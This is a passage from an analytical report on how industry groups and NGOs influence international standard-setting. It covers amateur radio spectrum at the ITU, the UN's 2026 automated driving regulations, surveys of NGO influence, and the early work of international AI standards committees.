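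France replied that the calculation ignored ways of sharing a band, such as switching frequencies automatically or reducing power, and that it was asking only for a study. The first objection was fair, because the IARU had assumed that both sides would transmit on the same frequency at the same time. But a study would have left the amateurs defending the band until the next conference, four years later, and the IARU thought it could already predict the result.

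Germany also opposed the French plan. Its own paper used a 1-watt transmitter above central Berlin and the same mapping software, and reached much the same conclusion. The two analyses are so alike that one probably drew on the other, or both on a common source. Germany's opposition helped the IARU because Germany could oppose the proposal as a government. A common European position needed at least ten governments in favour and, as a general guideline, no more than six against. At the August 2019 meeting of CEPT, the association of European regulators, delegates removed the band from the proposal, according to the American amateurs' society, ARRL (2019).

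Germany might have stopped the plan without the IARU, but it would have needed other governments to join it, and the IARU's paper gave them a reason to do so. Public protest seems to have had little effect. The IARU's president had warned that petitions would have very limited value and might do harm, according to ICQ Podcast's *IARU President Offers Assurances Regarding French 144-146 mhz Proposals*.

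At the main conference that autumn, the IARU sought more spectrum as well as protection for what it had. It asked for a primary allocation of 4 MHz, from 50 to 54 MHz, across the ITU region that covers Europe, Africa and the Middle East. Amateurs elsewhere already had this band. The technical work was less one-sided here. One study found that amateurs needed 4 MHz and another found that they needed 1.75 MHz. Further work showed that they would have to stay far from broadcasters and other existing users.

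Governments settled on a secondary allocation of 2 MHz for most of the region. Individual countries could go further, and 44 now have a primary allocation of at least 0.5 MHz, up from 11 before the conference, according to IARU's *WRC-19 Approves Region 1 50 MHz Allocation* (2019). Russia accepted only 0.2 MHz, on a secondary basis. The compromise drew largely on a proposal from CEPT, whose coordinator on the subject was also the secretary of the IARU's regional organisation. An Australian amateur, Dale Hughes, chaired the group that negotiated it. The amateurs got about half the spectrum they wanted, with weaker rights in most countries, but it is hard to see who would have pressed for any of it without the IARU.

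### The 2023 dispute over satellite navigation

The amateurs' hardest fight began after an amateur television relay in Europe interfered with a receiver for Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system. Amateurs have a secondary allocation at 1240–1300 MHz, where satellite navigation is one of the primary users. The European Commission insisted on putting the subject on the 2023 conference's agenda. Delegates agreed not to consider removing amateurs from the band, but they could still impose limits that would make the band useless to amateurs.

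ITU working groups then studied the problem for four years. An IARU survey of European societies supplied much of the data on how amateurs use the band, and satellite specialists worked out how much interference a navigation receiver can tolerate. Opposing governments kept the groups from finishing their guidance on power limits, so it went to the ITU's Radiocommunication Assembly, held the week before the conference. An employee of the American amateurs' society chaired the drafting group, as the United States had proposed, according to IARU's *Summary Meeting Report ITU-R Radio Assembly (ITU-R RA)* (2023). Russia and China argued that the assembly should not discuss the drafts, but the group agreed on a text at the last minute.

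The guidance was a concession by the amateurs, who keep a little over 2 MHz for wide signals such as television, 2 MHz for satellites, and 4 MHz for weak-signal work. In the rest of the 60 MHz-wide band, the recommended power levels are so low that the IARU thinks they "suppress any meaningful amateur activity". But governments can ignore the guidance, so the amateurs' main aim at the conference was to keep it from becoming compulsory.

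Hughes again chaired the negotiating group, and his colleague Peter Pokorny negotiated for Australia and spoke for the Asia-Pacific governments. *The long and winding road to WRC-23* (Hughes and Pokorny, 2023) describes seven sessions of bargaining. CEPT was considering incorporating the guidance into the treaty by reference, which would have made it binding. Australia, the United States and the regional groups for the Americas and the Asia-Pacific supported the amateurs. Delegates went back and forth between "shall", which creates a duty, and "should", which does not. In the end they used neither word for the guidance, and a treaty footnote merely refers readers to "the most recent version".

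The same footnote does use "shall" elsewhere, requiring governments to ensure that amateurs do not cause harmful interference to satellite navigation receivers and to act quickly when someone reports it. These requirements largely restate what a secondary allocation already means. The conference also ended the mandate for further studies, which spared the amateurs another four years of negotiation.

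Hughes had an obvious stake in the result, and the IARU and the Australian society paid for his trip. He writes that a chair has to be neutral, but he also recalls threatening to lock the delegates in before dinner until they reached a result. As chair he had some control over the timetable and the drafting, but he could not impose a text, because European governments and Russia could have kept objecting in his group or in the sessions above it. The amateurs did less well in the Americas, where the conference opened parts of their secondary bands at 3.3 and 10 GHz to mobile phone services, though at 10 GHz only in a few countries, according to IARU Region 2's *WRC-23, RA-23 and CPM27‑1 Outcomes*.

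### Money, numbers, expertise and allies

Chinese companies could pay staff to write papers and attend meetings, which mattered most when nobody else attended. This was not enough to get New IP adopted, because its opponents understood the technology at least as well and could also afford to take part. Amateur radio societies paid for a few trips, but volunteers did the work. During the pandemic, Hughes joined meetings from home in Australia, often from 8 pm to 4 am.

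A large delegation can cover more meetings, but it does not give a country extra votes. The number of radio amateurs did not help them much in itself either. The International Amateur Radio Union (IARU) valued amateurs' equipment for the 144 MHz band alone at about €450 million, but regulators got that figure from a technical paper, not from mass protests by amateurs.

Expertise worked best when a government could use it. Germany's paper contained calculations similar to the IARU's, and IARU volunteers could negotiate for Australia because they knew the subject better than most of the officials in the room. Huawei had considerable expertise and the support of some governments, but the ITU seeks consensus, and a few supporters cannot overcome determined opponents. The surveillance companies hardly needed allies on the fast route, which required only that no one object.

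The rules also favour the status quo. Opponents of New IP only had to prevent agreement, as did the amateurs when France wanted their band. When the amateurs wanted new spectrum, they had to accept about half of what they asked for. An organisation can use this advantage only if it attends and can persuade a government to object on its behalf.

### The case for company drafting

Many engineers would see nothing wrong with companies writing telecommunications standards, because companies employ most of the people able to write them. The study group that handled the surveillance texts also maintains H.264 and H.265, the video compression formats used in most phones, cameras and streaming services. Its experts develop these formats jointly with ISO and IEC, and at a single meeting in April 2021 they sent eight revised texts on video and images for approval. A video recorded on one company's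 phone plays on another's because competing firms agreed on the details. Few ministries could have designed such a format, and a bad format would have failed in the market.

The companies that write these formats have a financial interest in them, since a firm earns royalties if a standard includes its patented method. But its rivals attend the same meetings and have good reason to test its proposal, and manufacturers will not use a format that works badly. The surveillance texts had less of this protection. The 5G camera standard had only Chinese supporters, and a list of functions that a camera system should offer is closer to public policy than a compression method is. The people the cameras film do not buy the systems, so they cannot reject a bad one.

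Wingfield's remark about African states can also support the companies' case. A government that cannot write its own specification may be better off with a Chinese draft than with none, particularly if it would otherwise depend on a single supplier's private design. The remedy for a one-sided draft may be to involve more people, as the same study group has done on other subjects. It worked with the World Health Organization on a test for personal audio devices that protect users' hearing, and it provided captions and sign-language interpreters at its accessibility meetings so that disabled people could take part. It could also invite data protection authorities to work on the surveillance texts.

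## Automated driving rules at the UN vehicle regulations forum

At the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), carmakers help write rules that many governments enforce, whereas most of the standards that companies draft at the ITU are voluntary. Since 2020 some of the forum's rules have covered cars that drive themselves. The forum is part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe, but any UN member can take part, and the United States, China and Japan are among its most active members. In June 2026 it adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles.

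Carmakers had no vote on the UN forum's automated driving rules. Their associations supplied secretaries for the drafting group and submitted many papers, and the final text includes at least one of their proposals. The most important choice was to judge a vehicle by its maker's reasoned case that it is safe, with few fixed pass marks. That approach suited the industry, but several governments also wanted it.

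### The forum and its drafting groups

WP.29 meets three times a year and has six working parties. The working party on automated and connected vehicles, known as GRVA, was created in June 2018. Outside organisations normally need consultative status with the UN's Economic and Social Council to be admitted. In 2017 WP.29 changed its rules to admit organisations still waiting for that status, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that indexes WP.29 papers.

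Informal working groups write most of the text. The forum uses them for problems that are urgent or "require special expertise", according to the Climate and Clean Air Coalition's *World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations*. The group on automated driving started in early 2024, with co-chairs from Canada, China, the European Commission, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

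All four of its secretaries came from outside government. They represented OICA, the world association of carmakers; the American Automotive Policy Council, which speaks for the Detroit manufacturers; JASIC, a Japanese centre for vehicle standards; and SAE International, the engineering body that also wrote the battery-packaging standard for aircraft. Secretaries usually organise meetings and manage drafts. They cannot decide anything, but they see every proposed change early. CLEPA, the European parts suppliers' association, had no secretary but submitted many papers jointly with OICA.

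The forum runs two main treaties because governments check cars in two ways. Under the 1958 Agreement, a public authority approves each type of vehicle before anyone can sell it, and other countries that apply the same UN regulation accept the approval. European countries and Japan work this way. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator steps in afterwards if it finds a fault. The United States therefore stayed out of the 1958 Agreement and joined the 1998 Agreement instead, as did Canada and China.

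The 1998 treaty produces global technical regulations, which have no legal force until a government writes them into its own law. A government that is party to the treaty is expected to start that process, and if it decides it cannot adopt the text, it explains why in writing, according to the *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. Governments may also keep stricter rules. In November 2023 the forum's secretariat proposed starting work under both treaties, and the drafting group then prepared two regulations with nearly identical technical content.

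### From lane keeping to driverless cars

The forum adopted its first rules for a car that takes over from its driver in June 2020. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers, accelerates and brakes by itself on a motorway. It originally applied only up to 60 km/h, and the driver had to be ready to take back control on request. Engineers call this Level 3 automation. At Level 4, the car needs no human driver within the conditions it was built for.

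Regulation 157 has a fairly concrete safety test, which compares the automated car with a computer model of a "skilled and attentive human driver" in three kinds of event, such as another car cutting in. The car must avoid any collision that the modelled driver could have avoided, and other collisions count as unpreventable. According to *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021), the independent laboratory that conducts the physical tests chooses the exact speeds and distances.

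The benchmark is less objective than it looks. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) found that the results varied with how engineers described each event in numbers, the model of the driver and the criteria for judging its performance. The benchmark is also hard to extend to city driving. A motorway produces a few common kinds of conflict, but a taxi in a city meets cyclists, roadworks, police officers and children, in too many combinations to set a pass mark for each.

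Governments were already looking for a broader approach. A French paper to the forum's validation group, published by IRT SystemX (2020), proposed that inspectors audit the maker's safety rules and testing methods, then check the vehicle on closed tracks and public roads. OICA had promoted a similar combination of audits and tests. The European Union wrote its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles in 2022, so the idea had strong support among regulators before drafting of the global text began.

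### The vote of June 2026

The forum adopted both texts in Geneva on 24 June 2026. Twelve parties to the 1998 treaty voted for the global regulation, now Global Technical Regulation No. 26: Australia, Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Nigeria, Norway, Russia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The parallel text, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that use government approval and covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles.

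Reports differ on when the rules take effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported an expected start within about a month, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. The later date fits Regulation 185, because the 1958 treaty allows governments six months to object. The forum also amended about 90 older regulations so they can apply to vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals.

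China has moved fastest to turn the global text into law. On 30 July 2026 it published a compulsory national standard that applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. Its delegate had told the working party in January that the national rules would follow the draft but add more detail.

The United States will probably not adopt the text, because federal law requires its vehicle standards to be specific and objective. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes adoption as almost certainly out of the question. The firm expects the regulation to affect American practice indirectly, because manufacturers may use it as a common benchmark and regulators may draw on it when they judge a company's evidence.

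### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that a system is free from unreasonable risk. Suppose a company wants to run driverless taxis in one city at up to 50 km/h, except in snow. It must first define these limits, which engineers call the operational design domain. It then lists what could go wrong within them, such as a child running out from between parked cars. It claims that the taxi will handle this safely, explains why (the taxi's sensors cover the gap and it slows down beside parked cars), and supports the explanation with thousands of simulated runs, track trials with a dummy, and records of driving on real streets.

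The authority then checks whether the evidence is reliable. The company must show that its simulator is credible, for example by comparing its predictions with track results. Assessors can ask for demonstrations or run their own tests. The European Commission proposed guidance that would let them choose situations inside, at the edge of or beyond the vehicle's declared limits, and use simulation for some of the tests.

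The regulation also requires the manufacturer to have a safety management system, with documented responsibilities and procedures for finding and fixing hazards from the first design until the vehicle leaves service. Internal and external auditors examine the system periodically. After launch, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles, investigate dangerous events, report them to the authorities and use what it learns to correct the safety case. Each vehicle also carries a data recorder.

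This approach avoids a weakness of the cigarette test, which manufacturers could design their filters to pass, because there is no single published manoeuvre to prepare for. But the company chooses the claims and produces most of the evidence, so an authority needs engineers who can find what is missing. Countries with few specialists may have to rely on approvals granted elsewhere. Where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, the authorities might not examine the case until after an accident.

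Sidley notes that the draft set no objective, quantitative performance requirements and did not prescribe any technology. This benefits carmakers because the rules need not favour one company's cameras over another's laser sensors, and there is no numerical target for them to visibly miss. OICA and CLEPA praised the adopted rules for ensuring a high level of safety while leaving flexibility for innovation.

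### How safe is safe enough?

The type-approval regulation requires the system to be no less safe than a "competent and careful human driver". This is stricter than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. The regulation describes this standard as a general concept and does not specify a crash rate per kilometre.

The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026) shows that this standard was disputed in Britain, one of the co-chairs of the drafting group. The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, had considered three benchmarks: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident, and a driver who is safer than average. Respondents agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but not on how much safer. When the government later proposed the competent and careful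 standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Some wanted a higher standard, given what the vehicles can do, and others doubted that the vehicles could meet even this one.

Industry respondents argued that a higher standard would not match the emerging international rules and could not be measured. The government largely accepted this in June 2026, saying that a higher standard would place extra duties on developers and delay a technology that could save lives. It cited research by Waymo, the American robotaxi company, that found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles. That is good evidence about Waymo, but the department acknowledged that other companies' vehicles may perform differently.

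An international minimum thus became an argument against stricter national rules, as can happen with Codex's food standards. In this case the pressure came from policy, not from the 1998 treaty, which expressly allows stricter national rules. The carmakers cannot take sole credit for the benchmark, because the British Parliament had already put nearly the same words into law in 2024.

Debate then moved to the guidance document, which explains the regulation without adding duties. In May 2026 Britain proposed that each manufacturer explain whether it applies the benchmark by modelling a reference driver or by judging the vehicle's behaviour. A later draft, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats no approach as better than another. Two companies could therefore meet the same requirement in ways that are hard to compare.

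SAE pressed for a softer reading of another clause in the draft regulation, which stated that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". Taken literally, this meant that one crash during testing could be enough to fail an application. SAE submitted its first paper on the clause in December 2025. By May 2026 it was proposing that a company analyse the root cause of any collision in its own road tests or the official ones. If the system had contributed, the company would have to show before approval that it had dealt with the cause. Collisions after launch would go through the reporting system. This is a sensible way to treat a prototype, but it would turn an apparent ban on collisions into a duty for the company to investigate them.

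### Who reports an incident, and when?

The regulation makes the manufacturer responsible for reporting, so the disputes were over what triggers a report and who may see it. In December 2025 OICA and CLEPA submitted a paper on the confidentiality of in-service reports. Companies have fair reasons to protect design secrets, but road-safety researchers need access to the reports to check manufacturers' claims independently.

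SAE also wanted to narrow the meaning of "unreasonable risk" in the reporting guidance. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), it proposed that a performance problem should count only if an analysis of its frequency and severity showed an unreasonable risk within the vehicle's declared limits. The factors listed in the guidance would be examples to consider and would not prove such a risk by themselves. This is ordinary risk analysis in engineering, but it also gives a company more say over which problems it must treat as serious, because the company holds the data on how often they happen.

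OICA and CLEPA raised a more technical point about lorries. The rules link some reports to the triggering of a vehicle's crash recorder. The associations argued that a sudden slowdown or a final stop is an unreliable sign of a crash in a heavy vehicle, and that the slowdown trigger is too sensitive for storing data over several months. They preferred a trigger based on the airbag system, or a new trigger. Triggering the recorder less often would also mean fewer reports, which is in the associations' interest, but government engineers can test the argument against recorded braking data.

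Governments pushed in the other direction. France submitted guidance in early 2026 to make clear that the data recorder and in-service reporting are not "if applicable" requirements. In late January the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom proposed changes to the recorder rules, and OICA and CLEPA submitted their own version two days later. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* (2026) lists an agreed text on recording intervals dated 4 February, less than a week later. In May the working party set the interval for images, which had been left open, at seven seconds before and after the event.

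### Who drafted, and who was missing

GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* (2025) roughly shows who wrote the forum's papers. From late January to December 2025, it lists OICA or CLEPA as a source of 18 papers and SAE as the source of seven. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a non-profit that campaigns for safer roads, appears once, alongside the Netherlands. Britain submitted 26, alone or with other governments, and China submitted 13. Many papers carry no name, and a short paper can matter more than a long series, so the count is a better measure of effort than of influence.

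Two small changes can be traced to particular organisations. One began in December 2025, when OICA proposed clearer rules on the data companies keep to validate their simulations. The drafting group agreed on the content but left it out of the text. Experts in the working party noticed the omission in May 2026 and revised the drafts before the vote. Without OICA's paper the point might not have been raised, but it was narrow and governments had already accepted it.

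ETSC's success was about the same size. In some automated cars, the person inside must take over when asked, and the regulation requires the system to check whether that person is paying attention. One clause referred to the user's gaze towards "a" driving task relevant area. ETSC, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Canada proposed changing this to "the" relevant area and adding guidance that lists what the area includes, such as the windscreen, the mirrors and the instrument display. The drafting group reported accepting only three proposals for minor amendments between January and May 2026, including this one. The three governments could have made the change by themselves, so ETSC probably contributed by spotting the problem or helping with the wording.

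In May 2026 the working party considered a proposal from a newcomer, Sentient Futures, a non-profit concerned with animal welfare. Its expert asked for animals to be included in the definition of "other road user". Some experts wondered whether cars would then have to respond to insects. Others pointed out that an annex already described animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists. The working party did not change the definition but sent the proposal to the drafting group's July meeting in Brussels.

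No consumer association, drivers' union or disability organisation appears among the named authors in these lists, though some may have advised a government or attended without submitting a paper. Taxi and lorry drivers could lose work to the vehicles, and blind people have much to gain from them. The closest to a consumer representative was the FIA, the federation of motoring clubs that also governs motor sport. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA welcomed the rules but described them as a beginning and not a final validation of the technology.

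The safety of pedestrians and cyclists gave road-safety groups a specific reason to attend. In earlier comments on the EU's rules, ETSC objected that the official tests dealt mainly with other vehicles, although the rules would allow driverless cars in cities, where many people walk and cycle.

One argument for letting manufacturers draft the rules is that they know how their systems fail and hold most of the driving data, and rules they cannot follow would not improve safety. Manufacturers also want a single set of rules, because a car developed for one market might otherwise be barred from another. Governments share that aim. The American delegate thanked the American Automotive Policy Council for its "leadership" in developing the regulations, which suggests that the US government regarded the association as a partner.

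But governments depended less on the industry than they had on cigarette makers at ISO. The European Commission's research centre drafted papers on reporting, and a group at the University of Warwick submitted several on safety cases and data for training AI. China's industry ministry says it led the drafting of the core content and supplied test data, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). Xinhua is a state news agency, and the other co-chairs could make the same claim, but the 13 Chinese papers show that China's contribution was substantial.

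Even without the carmakers' associations, these governments would almost certainly have produced a regulation, probably one built around a safety case. It might have had more fixed requirements and fewer concessions on testing and reporting. Manufacturers could still have pressed their views, however, by lobbying their own governments.

The drafting group has another three years to improve the rules, with drafts of the next changes due by January 2028 and January 2029. Its unfinished subjects include in-service reporting, the data recorder, safety case requirements and remote assistance, in which control-room staff help a vehicle that cannot handle a situation on its own. The 2026 regulations do not address remote assistance, although robotaxi companies already use it.

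## What surveys across many international bodies find

Researchers tend to write case studies about disputes that left a good record, so case studies cannot show how often outside organisations succeed. Surveys cover hundreds of organisations, but with only a few questions for each. No large survey fits technical standard-setting exactly. The most thorough survey of NGOs includes no organisation that mainly writes technical standards, and the most thorough survey on standards covers only companies.

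### Trading information for access

*NGO Influence in International Organizations* (Tallberg, Dellmuth and colleagues, 2015) reports a survey, carried out between December 2011 and July 2012, of NGOs active at the UN's central bodies, its environment programme (UNEP), the African Union, the Council of Europe and the Organization of American States. The survey defined NGOs broadly, to include business associations, trade unions, foundations and research institutes. Of a random sample of 900, 423 completed the questionnaire. The response rate was 74% for the telephone interviews used at the UN's central bodies and 34% for the web form used at the other four organisations.

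The argument comes from research on lobbying in Washington and Brussels. Officials cannot be sure what a proposed rule will do or how the people affected will react, and international secretariats have few staff to find out. An NGO that specialises in the subject already knows a good deal and will share it for free, but it needs access to the meetings, which officials control. Officials therefore give access in return for information. They know that the NGO presents facts in a way that suits its cause, so they screen organisations before admitting them. Because screening takes resources and is imperfect, some of the bias gets through, and the decision differs from the one officials would have reached without the NGO.

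Respondents rated their organisation's impact on policy in the body it dealt with most, from 1 (none) to 10 (extremely high). Other questions covered possible causes of that impact. Tallberg and colleagues then used regression to estimate how the rating changes with each factor when the others stay the same. The table gives the results of their basic models. An asterisk marks an estimated change, or coefficient, at least as large as chance would produce less than 5% of the time if the factor had no effect.

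| Factor (scale) | UN, 173 NGOs | UNEP, 55 NGOs | Three regional bodies, 57 NGOs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying information (0–6) | 0.38* | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Opportunities for access (0–3) | 0.52* | 1.09* | 1.28* |
| Staff size (1–7) | −0.07 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Working with non-profit groups (0–3) | 0.22 | −0.56 | 1.41* |
| Working with for-profit groups (0–3) | 0.38* | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Mobilising public opinion (0–9) | 0.03 | 0.07 | −0.27* |

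A coefficient is the expected difference in influence between two NGOs that are one step apart on a scale and alike on all the others. At the UN, an NGO that scores 4 for supplying information rates its influence 0.38 points higher, on average, than one that scores 3, and the gap across the whole scale is 2.3 points. The gap between NGOs with no opportunities for access and those with many is about 1.6 points. Coefficients can mislead because the scales differ in length. Working with for-profit groups has the same coefficient as supplying information, but its scale has half as many steps, so the full difference is about 1.1 points. The UN coefficients for staff size and public campaigning are too close to zero to show any effect.

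Supplying information also seemed to help NGOs gain access at the UN and at UNEP. In the regional bodies it made no measurable difference to access or influence. Tallberg and colleagues suggest that this is because NGOs there work more on human rights and security, where governments guard their control closely. They interviewed 19 government and UN officials, most of whom emphasised expertise, knowledge of the people affected and informal contacts. A French diplomat said that a loud message was useless unless it could fit into the diplomatic process.

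Most NGOs did not think they had much influence. At the UN, 55% rated their influence at 5 or less, which was classed as low. The figure was 75% at UNEP and 47% in the regional bodies. UNEP's figure was high even though about three-quarters of its NGOs reported some or many opportunities to take part, and about as many often supplied information. Access and information help to explain why some NGOs report more influence than others, but having both did not guarantee influence.

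### How far to trust the ratings

The NGOs rated themselves, so Tallberg and colleagues checked whether organisations with a motive to distort their ratings had done so. NGOs that depend on membership fees, and so might want to impress their members, rated themselves no higher than others. For-profit groups, which might want to play down their influence, rated themselves no lower. These checks could not detect a bias shared by all the NGOs. One person also answered all the questions for each organisation, so a respondent inclined to answer positively might give high scores for information, access and influence alike, which would create a correlation even if no exchange had taken place.

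The direction of cause is also uncertain, since officials may give more access to an NGO that already has influence. The basic UN model accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the ratings, so causes that the survey did not measure could account for much of the rest.

The finding on staff size is weaker than it looks. About half of the organisations that declined the telephone interview said they lacked the resources to take part, and a group too poor to deal with the UN at all would not have been in the sample. When Tallberg and colleagues added NGOs' fields of work to the UNEP model, only 34 NGOs remained, and staff size became a significant predictor, at 0.61 points a step. With so few organisations, neither result is reliable.

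Technical standard-setters probably depend on outside expertise more than the UN's political bodies do, so the exchange argument should fit them better, though the survey cannot confirm this.

### Which bodies let outsiders in

Access is the only factor that mattered in all three groups. *Explaining the Transnational Design of International Organizations* (Tallberg, Sommerer and colleagues, 2014) examines why some bodies grant more of it than others. It covers the formal rules on access to 298 councils, committees, secretariats and other bodies, belonging to 50 organisations, from 1950 to 2010. It scores the rules on how deeply outsiders could take part and how many kinds of outsider qualified, with more weight given to rights that were permanent or written into a treaty.

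Non-state organisations' access to international bodies grew slowly until 1990 and quickly after the Cold War ended. Nearly three-quarters of the growth came from existing bodies that changed their rules. But 86 bodies were still completely closed in 2010, including the Executive Board of the International Monetary Fund.

Bodies whose member states were more democratic were more open to non-state organisations, and this was the strongest positive effect. Bodies also opened up when they needed outsiders to check that governments followed the rules and, after 1990, to run projects locally. Security bodies stayed much more closed. Protests against a body did little to open it.

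Decision-making bodies were the least open throughout. *Explaining cooperation between IGOs and NGOs*, a theoretical article from 2012, offers the explanation that governments acting together are unlikely to want NGOs present while they settle the final terms, although a single delegation may still work with an NGO that shares its position. Pacific delegations worked with their advisers in this way at the IMO.

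The technical complexity of a body's work had no significant effect on its openness, which is some evidence against the idea that officials trade access for expertise. Tallberg and colleagues suggest that international bodies instead get expertise from committees they create themselves, such as the International Whaling Commission's scientific committee of government specialists.

The cases suggest another explanation. At Codex and the IMO, many company experts came in on national delegations, which a dataset of access rules for outsiders does not capture. *De jure and de facto inclusivity in global governance* (Taggart and Haug, 2024) distinguishes formal from actual inclusion. A committee can be formally closed to outsiders and still be full of industry staff. Tallberg and colleagues themselves warn against assuming that influence increases with access.

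### Opening the door to keep control

Powerful governments may also have a selfish reason to let NGOs in. In a doctoral thesis, *Allies of Convenience*, McWard (2023) argues that American officials work with NGOs to change an organisation's rules when the United States starts to lose control of it. Once inside, the NGOs pursue their own aims, but their presence dilutes the influence of other participants and gives powerful governments more chances to intervene. McWard calls this an "alliance of convenience" because each side gets what it wants independently.

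The main example is the World Bank, where McWard describes American influence declining in the 1970s and NGOs gaining formal access from 1981. McWard used more than 1,000 archival documents to compile a record of NGO participation in the Bank from 1982 to 2011.

McWard's thesis is harder to establish across many organisations. An earlier conference poster by McWard, *Formalizing Informality*, reports that a large membership and competition from rival organisations were each associated with less access, although their combined effect was positive, as the theory predicts. In the dataset of 298 bodies, those with a democratic major power and no undemocratic one among their members tended to be more open than others only before 1990, but most of the opening came later. This does not refute McWard, because the measure records only which countries were members and does not capture whether Washington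 was losing votes.

The cases give the thesis limited support. The United States voted with the pilots and aircraft manufacturers at ICAO and treated the American carmakers' association as a partner at the vehicle forum, but there is no evidence that it created those seats to recover lost control. When it wanted to stop the IMO's emissions charge in 2025, it threatened governments with trade penalties. Weaker governments, including the Pacific islands at the IMO and Nepal at Codex, also gained from outside help.

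### Why European firms do better at ISO

Political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli surveyed companies in 2001 and 2002 about ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC. They received 1,385 responses, a rate of 32%, from firms in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and Britain. The firms made chemicals, rubber and plastics, medical devices, petroleum products, or iron and steel. Büthe and Mattli (2010) report in *Standards for global markets* that 93% of European firms but only 52% of American ones thought standards should be developed first and foremost at the international level. Most firms in both groups expected this to happen.

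They attribute the difference to how well each country's own system fits ISO's. A draft becomes more specific at each stage, and committees rarely reopen points they have settled, so a company must hear about a project early to influence it. ISO also expects each country to present a single position. Most European countries have one national standards body, which tells firms about international projects and settles their disagreements before the international meeting. The United States has several hundred standards organisations, which compete to sell their own standards and share news of international projects only with their members.

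The survey supports this account. By the public enquiry, the last stage at which firms can change the technical content, 83% of European firms typically knew about a coming standard, compared with fewer than 70% of American firms. American firms also reported more often that the initial proposal differed from their current practice. European firms were 11.5 percentage points less likely than otherwise identical American firms to take part rarely or never. After Büthe and Mattli controlled for factors such as exports and the cost of switching to the new standard, a firm's size made no difference to how often it took part.

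American standards bodies and firms have offered a different explanation. They complain that European countries, each with its own vote, increasingly vote as a bloc (American Institute for Contemporary German Studies, 2011). Both explanations could be true, since a common European position would also produce similar votes. But bloc voting cannot explain why American firms hear about projects later.

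*The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011), Büthe and Mattli's summary of their wider research in The Regulatory Review, reports that American interests tend to prevail in accounting standards because the United States has the better coordinated system in finance. A country's overall power does not easily explain why it does well in one field and badly in another.

The product survey is more than 20 years old, compared companies only with other companies, and did not include China, now a major participant in standards work. Evidence that ECOS published in 2025 shows how few consumer representatives sit in ISO's technical bodies, which suggests that good coordination among a country's firms does little for groups missing from the national committee. A multinational can also do some of the coordinating itself, as Philip Morris did when its team covered 23 countries before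 Europe limited tar.

### Where the cases fit and where they do not

Several of the cases fit well with the idea that organisations trade information for access. Aircraft manufacturers at ICAO and radio amateurs at the ITU had seats where experts discussed the text, and both brought calculations that governments could use. The pilots won their ban after the manufacturers joined them, which resembles the finding that NGOs working with for-profit partners at the UN report more influence. But Hendriksen found that a sound technical argument at the IMO changes a rule only if delegates consider the subject safe to leave to industry, and the survey did not measure whether delegates held that view. Missing information can also help an organisation, as gaps in the IMO's data helped shipowners in 2018.

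The survey's model also left out support from governments, which mattered in nearly every case. Germany could block the French plan for the amateurs' band, and the formula makers tended to win at Codex where exporting countries agreed with them. Government support may account for part of the variation in influence that the survey left unexplained.

Money mattered more in the case studies than in the survey. Cigarette companies could pay for laboratory trials that no health group could match, and Chinese firms could pay people to write dozens of surveillance papers. The survey counted permanent staff, which is a poor measure of an industry association's resources because an association with five employees can call on engineers from every company it represents.

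The evidence on publicity is also mixed. The radio amateurs' president thought petitions might do harm, which is consistent with the survey. But press reports may have helped stop the ITU's facial recognition draft. Publicity may be better at stopping a text than at shaping one, and a single score for influence would not show this difference.

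## Who is writing international AI standards

The ISO system that Büthe and Mattli surveyed now also produces standards for artificial intelligence. SC 42, a joint committee of ISO and the IEC, writes most of them. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) writes others, and a European committee, JTC 21, is drafting standards to support the EU's AI Act. Most of these standards cover how organisations should manage, document and check AI systems of all kinds, and only a few deal with the most advanced models.

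### SC 42 and its texts

ISO and the IEC set up SC 42 in 2017. By December 2020 it had published six standards and had 31 countries as participating members, according to ISO. ISO now credits it with 58 standards that support the UN's development goals.

SC 42's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, describes how an organisation should manage AI. The organisation has to decide who is responsible, assess risks, keep records and review the results, and an outside auditor can certify that it does so. The standard sets no limit on what a model may do, so two companies with very different models can hold the same certificate. SC 42 has also written standards on vocabulary, risk management, transparency, explainability and auditors.

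In late 2025, texts dealing more directly with the newest models were still being drafted. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce for people outside the committees, lists projects on the risks of generative AI, the quality of systems that answer text prompts, and the reporting of AI incidents. Another project covers red teaming, in which testers deliberately provoke or attack a system to find its failures. National bodies had just approved amendments adding generative AI to two of the committee's basic standards, three years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and an amendment on AI agents was still to come. No title on the list mentions dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon, although the red-teaming text could include tests for them.

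A January 2026 workshop held by JTC 1, SC 42's parent committee, identified "physical AI" (broadly, AI that acts through robots and other machines) as needing standards immediately (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026).

### The ITU's benchmark for foundation models

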